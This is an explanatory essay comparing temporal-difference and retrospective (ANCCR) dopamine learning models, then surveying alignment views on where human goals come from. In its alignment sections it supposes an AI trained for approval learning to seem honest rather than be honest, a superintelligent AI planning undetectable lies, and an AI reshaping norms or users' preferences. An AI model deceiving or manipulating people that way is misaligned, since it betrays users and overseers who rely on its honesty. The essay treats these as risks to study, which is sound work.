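P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

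In the example, this is 100% × 10/100, or 10%.

The model then combines the two associations into a "net contingency". If this passes a threshold, the animal adds "the tone leads to sugar" to its map of causes, and the tone becomes an event whose causes are also worth finding. Dopamine signals the net contingency adjusted for causes the animal already knows. For example, once a mouse learns that a light always comes before the tone, its dopamine response to the tone should shrink. This adjustment makes ANCCR resemble a reward prediction error in many ordinary experiments.

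The two models give different results because the terms in Bayes' rule change at different times. The animal can revise its estimate of the reward rate continuously, but it can revise the retrospective association only when a reward arrives, because it has no reward to trace back until then. The table continues the example in two alternative ways. The second row calculates the reward rate from only the latest 100 tones, because that estimate keeps up with recent experience.

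| Experience | Share of rewards that came after a tone | Rewards per tone | Predicted chance of sugar after a tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tones, 10 drops of sugar, all after a tone | 100% | 10/100 | 10% |
| Then 100 more tones and no sugar | 100% | 0/100 | 0% |
| Or 10 extra drops without a tone | 50% | 20/100 | 10% |

If the tone plays without sugar, the mouse stops expecting sugar, but its retrospective memory doesn't change. That memory weakens when sugar comes without the tone, even though the tone still predicts sugar as well as before.

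### Eleven tests

In 2022, Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which the two models predicted different results. They measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, because the evidence for reward prediction errors was strongest there.

In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, one every 12 seconds on average. The first drops should be the most surprising, so a prediction error should start high and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Under ANCCR, the dopamine response should instead start low and grow, because it depends on a record of past sugar that is empty at the start. The response grew in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. It was also larger after a long wait than after a short one, whereas a prediction error should be larger when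 a reward comes sooner than expected.

In other tests, a tone came three seconds before the sugar. When the researchers permanently extended the delay to nine seconds, the mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly, although discounting should have reduced it. When sugar no longer followed the tone, the mice stopped licking in anticipation, yet their dopamine response to the tone remained well above zero. The response fell faster when sugar still followed every tone but the mice also got extra sugar at other times. Both results match the table.

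The most direct challenge to temporal-difference (TD) learning came from an experiment that presented two cues in sequence before a reward. In TD learning, the prediction error at the second cue teaches the animal to value the first. The researchers silenced dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. This prevented any learning in their TD simulations, but every mouse learned the task, and the first cue came to trigger a positive dopamine response.

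Several of these tests count only against simple versions of TD. For example, the prediction that extra sugar should leave the response to the tone unchanged holds only if the model ignores the time between trials. Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out every choice of states, and Namboodiri complains that this flexibility makes the theory impossible to falsify. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, trained rats on two cues paired with different foods, then gave them one of the foods for free as well. The rats lost interest mainly in the cue for that food, and ANCCR fitted their dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model did. But Qian and colleagues later reproduced these results with two TD models that better represented the time between trials.

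### Nine trials instead of ninety-four

ANCCR also predicts that the amount an animal learns from each reward should be proportional to the time between rewards. This follows because Bayes' rule works only if its terms describe the same period. An association learned over the past hour shouldn't be combined with a reward rate from the past minute, because the world may have changed. If the period is an hour, a mouse rewarded every minute updates its retrospective association 60 times, so each reward should shift the association by about 1/60. A mouse rewarded every ten minutes updates it six times, so each reward should shift it by about 1/6.

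Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, using two groups of 19 mice. Both groups heard a quarter-second tone and then received sugar water, with about a minute between trials for one group and ten minutes for the other. The first group began to lick in anticipation after 94 trials on average, and the second after 8.8. Both groups needed roughly an hour and a half of training, so having about ten times as many trials in that time did not help the first group learn sooner. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

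The rule also held for gaps of 30 seconds, where mice needed about 176 trials, and five minutes, where they needed about 17. Mice that learned to freeze at a tone before a shock needed a third as many trials when the shocks were three times as far apart. With an hour between trials, however, mice needed 3.6 trials rather than the 1.3 the rule predicts.

The ten-minute mice had only six trials a day, so they may have learned faster because they were thirstier or had more nights of sleep per trial. To test this, Burke and colleagues gave another group six trials a day at one-minute intervals. After 40 trials, these mice had learned no more than the original one-minute group. Keeping them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after the last trial did not significantly improve their learning.

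Another group of mice showed that learning depends on the gap between rewards rather than the gap between tones. They heard a tone every minute but got sugar after only half the tones. They needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as mice that got sugar every time. The effect was also partly specific to the kind of reward. When mice with ten-minute gaps received chocolate milk in between, they learned about the sugar in 12 trials, fewer than the 27 or so predicted from the combined rate of rewards.

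Standard TD learning doesn't predict any of this. The modeller chooses its learning rate α, and with a fixed α the mouse learns about the same amount from each pairing however long it has waited. Spreading the trials out tenfold should then make learning take about ten times as long. A TD model that gives value to the time between trials does slightly better, because longer gaps make waiting less valuable and the tone a bigger improvement. But Burke and colleagues tried many settings of such a model and found none that reproduced the proportional rule.

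The simplest amendment is to make the learning rate, α, proportional to the time between rewards. This fitted the mice's licking much better, but ANCCR was still about 16 times more likely by the study's measure of fit. The amended model also got the final size of the dopamine responses wrong. Burke and colleagues call the amendment ad hoc. TD learning updates its values at every moment, so nothing in it explains why the learning rate should depend on the time between rewards, let alone the time between rewards of one kind.

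Replay is a more interesting amendment. If mice rehearse recent trials in memory during the long gaps, a TD learner would have many more trials to learn from than the experimenter counted. Burke and colleagues object that other experiences should compete for rehearsal and slow learning, yet mice that heard a meaningless tone every minute between trials learned just as quickly. This result would make sense if the brain mostly replays experiences that ended in reward. But as they point out, that kind of replay would closely resemble looking back from rewards, and might even be how the brain does it.

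Retrospective learning also has a rival outside the debate over prediction errors. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) argue that how animals learn depends on how much information a cue gives about when food will arrive. Their measure compares the rate of reward during the cue with the overall rate in that place. It explains why rats in their experiments that got food only between tones learned more slowly when longer gaps gave them more food per gap. However, withholding half the rewards halves both rates and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the theory can't explain why Burke's mice then needed half as many rewards to learn.

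The timing of the dip in dopamine when an expected reward fails to arrive is also hard for TD learning to explain. In TD learning, the response to the tone and the dip both depend on the tone's learned value, so they should develop together. In the mice that got sugar half the time, the response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip after 107. ANCCR can produce this delay because it counts a missing reward as an event only once the animal has firmly learned to expect one. Burke and colleagues accept that a TD model that learned the timing of rewards later might produce the same delay.

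### Erasing a memory

When a cue stops leading to a reward, animals stop responding to it, which psychologists call extinction. But if the reward returns, they usually relearn much faster than they learned the first time, so some memory must have survived. Simple TD learning has trouble explaining this because it lowers the cue's value to zero and keeps no other record. In ANCCR, the surviving memory is the retrospective association, and giving the reward without the cue erases it.

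Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested this prediction in a preprint. Mice first learned that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half the time. The researchers then stopped rewarding A, but different groups had different experiences with B:

| Group | Experience while A went unrewarded | Relearning of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only A | Fast |
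| 2 | A mixed with rewarded trials of B | Slow |
| 2, with dopamine neurons silenced after B's rewards | The same as group 2 | Fast |
| 3 | Five days of A alone, then days of rewarded B alone | Slow |

Neither tone then led to sugar for any of the mice until the original rule returned. Group 1 relearned A within a few trials. Group 2 took as long as it had the first time, and 7 of its 19 mice never relearned A. Both groups had heard A without sugar until they stopped responding to it, but only group 2 had also received sugar without hearing A first.

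The optogenetic test supports a role for dopamine. The researchers used light to silence dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area for five seconds after each reward that followed B. The mice drank the sugar as usual, but later relearned A quickly, as though those rewards had not weakened the memory. Control mice that received the light but lacked the light-sensitive protein relearned slowly.

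Supporters of prediction errors explain surviving memories differently, with latent-cause models, in which the animal infers which hidden situation it is in and keeps separate predictions for each. *The computational nature of memory modification* proposes that a large prediction error leads the brain to infer a new latent cause. A mouse that hears A without sugar many times might therefore infer that it is in a new situation and leave its old predictions unchanged. When the sugar returns, the mouse infers that it is back in the old situation and responds at once.

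One latent-cause model, published by Redish and colleagues in 2007, also explains the difference between groups 1 and 2. In that model, the mice in group 2 believe they are still in the old situation because B still leads to sugar, so they overwrite their old prediction about A. But the model did not predict the effect of silencing dopamine. Other latent-cause models, and a neural network of the kind that Qian and colleagues used, failed to reproduce even the difference between groups 1 and 2.

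Jeong and colleagues added group 3 to test what all latent-cause models have in common. During its first five days, this group had the same experience as group 1, so under these models the mice should have inferred a new situation and preserved the old memory. They then had days of rewarded B trials without A, so they had no chance to relearn A during that time. They still relearned A slowly afterwards. This is the best evidence in the preprint for looking back, because the rewards seem to have changed the memory of a tone that the mice had stopped responding to more than two days earlier. A fourth group received sugar with no cue instead of the B trials and relearned both tones slowly, which ANCCR also predicts.

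The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced sugar with alcohol, and when they used shocks. They also report preliminary data from recreational cocaine users who took the drug in a hospital research unit, away from the places and people they associated with it. The users reported using less cocaine over the following year. This fits the theory, but they could have cut down for other reasons, and Jeong and colleagues call for controlled trials.

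### The case for looking forward

The main experimental argument against ANCCR comes from Qian and colleagues, who found that mice lost interest in an odour that preceded water when extra water came without warning, but not when a second odour announced the extra water. The first odour preceded about 30 rewards in every 100 trials, and the extra water added about 30 more. The share of rewards preceded by the first odour therefore fell from all to half whether or not the extra water was announced, so ANCCR should predict the same loss of interest in both cases.

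Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none gave the right pattern. They attribute the failure to the model subtracting an average rate of events, which discards information about what the animal expects at each moment between trials. A TD error keeps that information because it compares what the animal expects after the odour with what it expected just before. In effect, it measures how much difference the odour makes. They argue that this already captures much of what people mean by one thing causing another, without the need to look back.

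Jeong and colleagues reply in the 2026 preprint that the mice probably generalised between the two odours. If a mouse treats both as "an odour that comes before water", some odour still precedes every reward when the extra water has its own cue. That would protect the first odour's association, at least for a while. Qian's study offers some independent support. Its mice learned about the second odour unusually fast, and its neural networks came to represent the two odours almost identically. In the preprint's own experiment, group 2 was slower than group 1 to stop responding to A, as if the rewarded tone had protected A's association.

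The reply is plausible, but generalisation wasn't part of ANCCR when Qian and colleagues tested it. Adding it later is much like choosing new states for a TD model, so Namboodiri's side can no longer claim that only its opponents need to make such changes. It would help to repeat Qian's experiment with a second cue that mice are unlikely to confuse with the first, such as a flash of light, and to run it long enough for any generalisation to fade.

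An animal's licking can also differ from its learned prediction, which weakens any argument that relies on licking alone. According to *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, a follow-up from the TD side, licking in such experiments varies with the dopamine response to a cue and not with the cue's value. Two of Burke's mice, by contrast, had a normal dopamine response to the tone but did not lick in anticipation.

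Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that looking back demands less of an animal than predicting everything. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* counters that TD algorithms need very little memory, which is how TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon at a human level on 1990s computers. It also disputes that looking back is unique to ANCCR. A TD learner uses the error at a reward to correct the values of earlier states, and the forward-looking and backward-looking descriptions of TD learning are mathematically equivalent.

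The success of these algorithms shows that TD learning can solve hard problems, so it is a reasonable guess that something like it might have evolved. Their success is weaker evidence about how mice learn, because a program can play as many games as necessary, while Burke's mice learned from nine drops of sugar water.

The essay's experimental points are harder to answer. In a virtual-reality study from 2020, researchers suddenly teleported mice closer to a reward or farther from it. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens briefly rose or fell, as it should if it tracks changes in value from one moment to the next. Jeong and colleagues said that ANCCR could reproduce these results, but according to The Transmitter, the output of their code doesn't match the recordings. ANCCR also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a reward with a 90% chance of arriving is omitted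 than when one with a 10% chance is. The circuit that Campbell and colleagues found subtracts one moment's value from the next, as TD learning requires.

For now, ANCCR better explains how spacing affects learning and what erases a memory, while TD learning better explains how dopamine changes from moment to moment. The brain may well do both, for example by looking back to decide which events to track and then predicting forward from them.

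### Dopamine as a learning rate

ANCCR is one of several theories in which dopamine controls how much an animal learns instead of signaling the error in a prediction. In the TD rule, the change in value is the learning rate α times the prediction error δ, and dopamine is δ. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) proposes that dopamine is closer to α. It also suggests that mice directly adjust their tendency to act in certain ways, instead of first learning how valuable each situation is.

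Their evidence comes from detailed measurements of face and body movements while untrained mice learned that a cue led to a reward. How strongly a mouse's dopamine neurons first responded to the reward correlated with how its learned behaviour developed, but not with the growth of the dopamine response to the cue, which the standard theory treats as a sign of learned value. Artificially changing dopamine, at strengths matched to natural signals, also had several effects that value learning does not predict. However, Burke and colleagues note that ANCCR is the only one of these theories that explains why learning depends on the time between rewards.

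If dopamine sets the learning rate, a large burst reflects how much the animal should learn from an event, not how much better the event was than expected. The equation that recovers reward from a prediction error would then give meaningless answers if applied to dopamine. ANCCR causes a similar problem because it treats both shocks and sugar as events whose causes are worth learning.

### How attachments form and fade

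For someone inferring a person's values from behaviour, the choice between these models mostly affects predictions about how those values change. An observer using standard TD learning would count pairings, and so expect someone who has enjoyed a café fifty times in a month to be more attached to it than someone who has enjoyed it five times. Burke's results suggest that the number of visits may matter much less than the period they span. Nobody knows whether this holds for people over weeks or months, and in mice the exact proportion no longer held at intervals of an hour.

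Suppose a smoker who always had a cigarette with coffee has drunk coffee without smoking for a year. A simple TD learner would have lost the association, so an observer using that model would expect one cigarette to do little harm. In both ANCCR and latent-cause models, the old memory is intact and could return after a few cigarettes. An AI assistant helping the person stay off cigarettes would need a model with some lasting memory of this kind, but either of these would be enough.

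The choice between them matters more for advice on weakening the association. One way is to drink coffee without smoking, which is ordinary extinction. ANCCR implies that getting nicotine without coffee, perhaps from a patch, would be more effective. In the memory-erasure preprint, Jeong and colleagues suggest that supervised treatment with opioid substitutes may work partly this way, by separating the drug's effects from the cues of street drug use. But they warn that the association may only shift to the clinic, in which case the best hope is to attach it to cues the patient will rarely encounter again.

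Aversions are harder, because treating a fear of dogs the same way would mean causing pain when no dog is around. Jeong and colleagues looked for an alternative in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain where some neurons track how often rewards come. After ordinary extinction, silencing this area for five seconds after each reward kept mice from quickly relearning the link between cue and reward while the treatment continued. The researchers suggest that brain stimulation might one day limit relapse in people without exposing them to the drug or the trauma.

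Like TD learning, ANCCR assumes that things such as nicotine, sugar or company are rewarding and doesn't explain why. Someone who no longer links coffee with cigarettes may enjoy nicotine as much as ever. An observer could therefore be wrong about how the person learns, and mispredict when a craving will return, but still be right about what the person finds rewarding.

But the two questions are sometimes hard to separate. Suppose an observer assumed a fixed learning rate and saw one of Burke's mice learn in 9 trials and another in 94. The observer might conclude that the first mouse found sugar far more rewarding, although the sugar was the same and only the spacing between trials differed. The observer could correct this mistake by measuring licking after training, when both groups licked about four times per second.

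## The view that the source of human goals matters more than the learning rule

None of the models described so far explains where rewards come from. Some alignment researchers think this gap matters more than anything neuroscientists dispute about dopamine, because one learning rule can produce opposite goals. A game-playing program that gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat will learn to win, but the same program will learn to lose if its programmer swaps the two scores.

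Some researchers, including Steven Byrnes, trace human goals to innate drives. Others trace them to concepts that people learn, mostly from each other. Both groups doubt that the details of dopamine are the main obstacle to alignment, but they give nearly opposite advice about what to put into an AI.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that is mostly innate. The first, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In his account, its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through experience. The second, the Steering Subsystem, consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies most of its circuits, which send the Learning Subsystem rewards and other training signals. A squirrel and a human may have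 similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a human's rewards high social status.

The division would explain why mammals process vision twice, once in the cortex and once in the superior colliculus of the midbrain. A mouse runs for cover when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a bird of prey. Byrnes argues that the genome couldn't attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because which neurons there come to represent such a shape depends on what the mouse has seen. The reaction needs a detector whose position is fixed from the start.

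Surveys of cell types also fit the division. Yao and colleagues mapped cell types across the whole mouse brain in 2023 and found fewer but sharply different types of neuron in the upper parts, and many more, closely related types in lower parts such as the hypothalamus and midbrain. A general learning algorithm can reuse a few cell types many times, while a large collection of innate reactions might need a separate type for each. But these lower regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, so their variety is only weak evidence that they set an animal's goals.

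The size of the genome is another reason to expect something like this arrangement. In a chapter of the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador estimates that listing every connection in a human brain could take 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters, worth two bits each, so it is more than 100,000 times too small to hold that list. It must contain general rules for wiring instead. Zador thinks these rules also give a newborn brain rich starting assumptions, which is hard to reconcile with a cortex that learns everything from scratch. If he is right, some of what people care about may depend on the early wiring of the cortex, and copying the brain's reward function would not reproduce that part.

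Copying the brain's reward function would be difficult. In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent receives a single number from its environment, by a rule that never changes. Mineault and colleagues point out that the brain's rewards are internal, varied, tied to bodily needs and different at different ages. A designer who wanted an AI to enjoy company as people do would have to decide what inside the AI registers company, how to weigh it against other rewards, how much is enough, and whether to copy a toddler's need for it or an adult's.

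Innate circuits also have no access to abstract ideas such as debt or popularity, so Byrnes needs to explain how these circuits could reward thoughts about them. In his account, the narrow predictors described earlier estimate which innate reactions a thought is likely to set off, and the Steering Subsystem uses those estimates to rate the thought. For example, the predictors may predict tears from the thought of kittens shivering in the rain. Thoughts rated as good last and can lead to actions, while those rated as bad are replaced by others. In this scheme, a reward can depend on what a person is thinking as well as on what happens to them.

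### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes doubts that an AI would develop a conscience just by becoming intelligent. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can learn to answer questions about honour and justice correctly without being motivated to behave well. His evidence is informal and comes partly from people he has known, but it illustrates the difference between knowing what people value and caring about it. An AI might therefore need some substitute for the social instincts that make most people care.

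Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, calls the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point". He proposes that much of human social life grows out of four innate rewards, which depend on how a person thinks someone else is feeling:

| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about oneself |
|---|---|---|
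| Friend | Sympathy Reward: a wish for friends to be happy | Approval Reward: a wish for friends to admire one |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: a wish for enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: a wish to pick fights |

Approval Reward can work when nobody else is present. Someone whose friends admire knowledge of wine may feel proud while reading about wine alone, because imagining the friends' reaction is pleasant. Over time this can become part of the person's self-image. A smoker who admires athletes might feel ashamed of smoking even when no athlete will see it.

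Byrnes would leave the two hostile rewards out of an AI and keep versions of the others. Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because a powerful AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to a table and drip heroin into them. Approval Reward should push against this by making the AI want to be honest, follow social norms and respect what people ask for.

The four rewards are still a hypothesis. Byrnes developed it from general principles of brain function and from everyday behaviour, and says it needs much more experimental work, including detailed maps of the brain's wiring. If sympathy turns out to depend on a different circuit, the theory will be wrong about the brain. An AI designer could still use the idea, because an artificial drive needs to produce good behaviour, whether or not it matches the human one.

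### How the drives could fail

One of the three possible failures Byrnes discusses at length is that the AI might care about the wrong things. People seem to recognise other people partly by innate cues such as faces, speech sounds and ways of walking, but they can also feel sorry for a teddy bear or feel nothing for a stranger. Better detectors would solve only part of this problem. Byrnes thinks people often stop empathising with someone because ignoring that person feels better, and an AI with Sympathy Reward might learn to do the same.

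Good behaviour might also depend on the risk of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI could plan lies that nobody would discover, so the same fear would not restrain it. But Byrnes doubts that fear explains his own honesty, because he worries about being caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't mind, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that pride in honesty can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it forms in the right way. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but one unusually scrupulous person's introspection can't establish it.

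A desire for some outcome could still slowly override the desire to behave well. An AI that wanted people to feel pleasure and also wanted to obey social norms might gradually change the norms until they allowed the heroin drips. Byrnes answers that very strong Sympathy Reward would produce this result and very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without overwhelming everything else. He admits that nobody knows the right strength. There may not be one, because the AI could switch abruptly from indifference to obsession as the strength increased, or a strength that was safe at first could become unsafe as the AI grew more capable.

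Byrnes's preferred design would give an AI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. He hopes it would then come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. The more obvious method is to reward the AI when chosen people approve of it, but he expects this to teach it to seem honest, which is easier to learn than being honest because it immediately affects how the listener reacts. He expects even his preferred plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

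### How much Byrnes needs to know about learning

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes assumes that somebody has already discovered how the cortex and related areas produce human intelligence, has built an AI that works the same way, and is asking what reward function to give it. He still relies on some broad facts about the learning algorithm, including that it combines reinforcement learning with a model of the world and that it never stops learning. Most of the disputes about dopamine would not affect these facts. Byrnes has said that he and one neuroscientist disagree about the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, but that the disagreements probably aren't very important for alignment.

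Even so, two problems in the notes depend on the details of how learning works. One is what keeps pride in honesty stable. Someone who loves clear explanations tends to feel that other people will admire them too. If this feeling depends on a false belief that everyone has the same tastes, a clever AI would soon correct the belief and might lose the pride. If the feeling arises because feelings about one thought spill over into another, the pride could last. Byrnes leans towards the second explanation and calls the question very important, but it concerns learning rather than innate drives.

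The other problem is when to stop training. Suppose designers use human-labelled examples to train an AI to be averse to dishonesty. If training never stops, the AI will eventually meet situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If training stops, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing, and the aversion may end up attached to the wrong things. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable. Temporal-difference (TD) learning and ANCCR, the retrospective model, make different predictions about which experiences erase an old association, so a designer who used either rule would need to know how long the aversion would last.

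### Values as learned concepts

Byrnes was disagreeing with Beren Millidge, the neuroscientist who led the work on the Reward Bases model. Millidge thinks that most of the values worth giving to an AI are abstract concepts in the cortex, which people learn mainly through language, and that innate drives influence these concepts but don't determine them. He presents this account as speculative and almost certainly wrong in places.

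In Millidge's account, the cortex learns by predicting what it will see and hear, much as a language model learns by predicting text. People talk constantly about fairness, loyalty and freedom, so a child who learns to predict what people say will form concepts of them. Praise and punishment then attach good or bad feelings to some of these concepts. Finally, the prefrontal cortex learns habits of thought that serve these concepts, such as asking "what should I do?" before acting. Innate rewards matter most when a person is hungry, cold or in danger. Once those needs are met, Millidge thinks, culture has much more influence over what the person pursues.

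Feelings can also spread between concepts without any new reward. Suppose the brain represents each concept as a list of numbers x and scores it with a list of weights w:

v = w · x

If w is (1, 0), then "freedom" at (1, 0) scores 1 and an unfamiliar policy at (0, 1) scores 0. A politician who keeps mentioning the two together teaches listeners to associate them. If this moves the policy to (0.6, 0.8), its score rises to 0.6, although the listeners have learned nothing about what it would do. Millidge thinks much propaganda works this way. An observer who tracked only rewards and the errors in predicting them would miss the change. (Dopamine may still play some part, since the experiments on rats with neutral cues suggest that it helps animals learn associations that have nothing to do with reward.)

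Millidge's account implies that an AI trained on human writing should form concepts of human values without having a human brainstem. Training must then make it care about those concepts, which Millidge considers the most uncertain step in the near term. Byrnes's worry about approval applies to this step. If human raters reward answers that look honest, training could attach the reward to the concept of honesty or to that of appearing honest, and the ratings alone might not show which.

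Byrnes and Millidge agree more about the neuroscience than about what to build. Millidge accepts that innate rewards shape adult values and describes their difference as one of degree. But he associates the dangerous side of human nature with innate drives for status, power and survival, and would rather leave them out of an AI where possible. Byrnes, however, expects an AI without social drives to be ruthless. Millidge also expects advanced systems to be built around language models, which already contain human concepts, while Byrnes is preparing for systems that depend much more on reinforcement learning. Byrnes has said that if he shared Millidge's expectations, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus.

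### Shards and mammals

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, lies between these positions. They assume that the innate rewards are fairly simple and that complicated values grow out of them through learning. Each time a toddler drinks juice and finds it rewarding, the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to the juice. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. At first the juice shard may only make the toddler reach for a nearby cup. Later it can favour plans that lead to juice, such as asking a parent to buy some.

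In this theory, people pursue the things their shards favour, such as juice, rather than reward itself. A person who knows that heroin would be intensely rewarding can refuse it because their existing shards favour friends, work and health. A smoker might have one shard that activates with morning coffee and another that activates when they play with their children. An observer who saw only the coffee breaks would learn about only the first. The theory explains such conflicts easily, but unless it specifies how many shards a person has and how they compete, it can explain almost any choice after the event.

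Millidge draws on shard theory but thinks it overemphasises patterns of behaviour. In his view, the important shards are patterns of thought, such as the habit of judging an action by its consequences or by the character of the person who did it.

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) includes both innate drives and culture in an early version of the three-part division of human values described at the start. For the mammalian part, it uses the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. It links only seeking closely to dopamine. The others depend on areas such as the hypothalamus and amygdala, or on other chemical messengers such as oxytocin. If Panksepp's list is roughly right, even a perfect theory of dopamine would leave much of the mammalian part of human values unexplained.

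In an example from Sarma and Hay, a household robot knows that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't know that the family loves it. If such a list led the robot to expect mammals to form attachments, the robot would be less likely to cook the pet, even before seeing anyone stroke it.

They also suggest that people's values may conflict less than they appear to. If one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian, the first may really want spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. They hope that many larger conflicts also rest on shared mammalian values, and some probably do. But two people who feel the same protective love for their children can still want incompatible things for them.

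The proposal uses mammalian values both as assumptions about people and as the core of the AI's own goals. These uses need different lists of values. An AI that tries to understand people should know about rage, but an AI with human-like drives would be safer without it. Sarma and colleagues later identified a more basic obstacle, that many findings in biology and psychology may not be reproducible, and started a project to choose studies worth repeating before anyone relies on them.

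### A song as a standard

Songbirds provide a test of whether learned ideas can act as rewards. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually his father, and practises for weeks until he can sing something close to it. Finches raised by foster parents of another species learn the foster father's song, so the genome can't contain the song they are trying to match.

In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in adult finches while a computer played a distorting sound over one syllable of the song about half the times the bird sang it. Neurons that project to the song circuit fired less after a distorted syllable and more when the syllable was undistorted. No food or other external reward followed in either case. The neurons responded as if singing well were a reward that the bird was never sure of getting.

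This experiment doesn't prove that the birds were comparing their singing with a memory of the tutor, because the distorted syllable also differed from their own usual song. Young birds provide better evidence because they are still learning the song. Kasdin and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine in the song circuit of young finches was higher after attempts closer to the version they eventually learned.

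The standard also seems to apply only to singing. In 2018, Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg found that finches learned to change how they sang a syllable to avoid triggering a burst of noise, but were attracted to perches that triggered the same noise. Flashing lights drove them away from perches but had no such effect on their songs. An observer trying to tell whether finches like the noise would reach opposite conclusions from their singing and their choice of perch.

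The results support Millidge's view that something an animal learns from others can become a standard for judging its own behaviour, but also Byrnes's view that innate circuits determine what kind of thing the animal learns and which part of the brain is trained with it. Innate tendencies also seem to influence the songs that finches pass on. Finches raised without a tutor sing abnormal songs. Fehér and colleagues reported in 2009 that when young birds copied these songs, and later generations copied them in turn, the songs came to resemble those of wild finches within three or four generations.

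A violinist who winces at a wrong note while practising alone may be similar to the finch. An observer who knew every innate human drive, but not how the piece should sound, couldn't predict the wince. The comparison is limited because the violinist can decide that the teacher's interpretation was dull and adopt another, while a finch, as far as anyone knows, doesn't judge whether its father's song is worth copying.

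### Whether a source can settle what someone values

This ability to reconsider is the basis of an objection to both camps. Even a complete account of where someone's goals come from might not show which of them the person should want an AI to serve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) complain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI researchers use "reward" for several things, including a signal that promotes learning, the desirability of a situation, and a goal. Someone who conflates these will mistake what trains a person for what the person has reason to want.

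Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty, health or beauty, then tries to weigh the results against each other, and finally chooses. The second stage can fail. For example, someone may be unable to say whether it is better to stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A model that adds the separate evaluations into one reward will always produce an answer, even when the person has none. Rewards that depend only on the current situation and action are also poorly suited to representing a promise, because its importance comes from something that happened earlier.

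The objection is strong in the smoker's case. Byrnes can explain the craving by an innate reward and the wish to quit by a desire for approval. Millidge can explain the wish by learned concepts of health and responsibility. Either explanation might be true, but neither gives the wish to quit more authority than the craving. Byrnes has suggested that people's desires about their own desires come disproportionately from a drive for social status. For example, people may intend to study Swahili because the thought of studying it is rewarding, then fail to study because the work isn't. If so, what people endorse on reflection could partly be what makes them look good. Their reflection would still have some value, since a smoker who first thought about quitting to impress a doctor can be right that smoking is harmful.

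Byrnes's best reply is that an argument about what someone ought to do can succeed only if it appeals to something they already care about. If a stranger insists that people ought to put pebbles in their ears because their ears have no pebbles in them, the listener will keep asking why that matters. An AI could likewise follow every step of a moral argument and remain unmoved. Someone who wants to build an AI that acts on good reasons therefore has to ask where caring comes from, even though the answer won't show which reasons are good.

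The model could also include reflection, with an AI trying to work out what someone would want if they knew more and had more time to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution because it works when people change their minds by learning facts or correcting mistakes. But people also change without becoming better or worse informed, as when they practise an art until they love it or come to accept the limits of an oppressive life. In such cases there may be no fact about what the better-informed person wanted all along.

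Reflective endorsement also has problems as a standard. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels, that these form partly through interaction, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. An AI might satisfy people's expressed preferences by shaping what they want, and it could shape their reflective judgments in the same way. If an assistant talked to a smoker every day for a year, the smoker's considered view of smoking might owe a great deal to the assistant, whether or not that view favored quitting.

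Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant could offer to help the smoker quit, and not hide the cigarettes, without first deciding which desire was the real one. This avoids some of the difficulty, but the assistant would still have to predict which kinds of help the smoker would welcome and which would feel like manipulation. Knowledge of drives and learned concepts would help it make that prediction.

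An AI with human-like drives would raise the same difficulty about its own values. If its designers lock in certain values, such as a hatred of torture, they may prevent moral progress and make the AI brittle when the world changes. If they don't, they can't predict what it will want after it has learned much more than they know. Byrnes calls this "the value drift dilemma", and neither choice seems acceptable to him.

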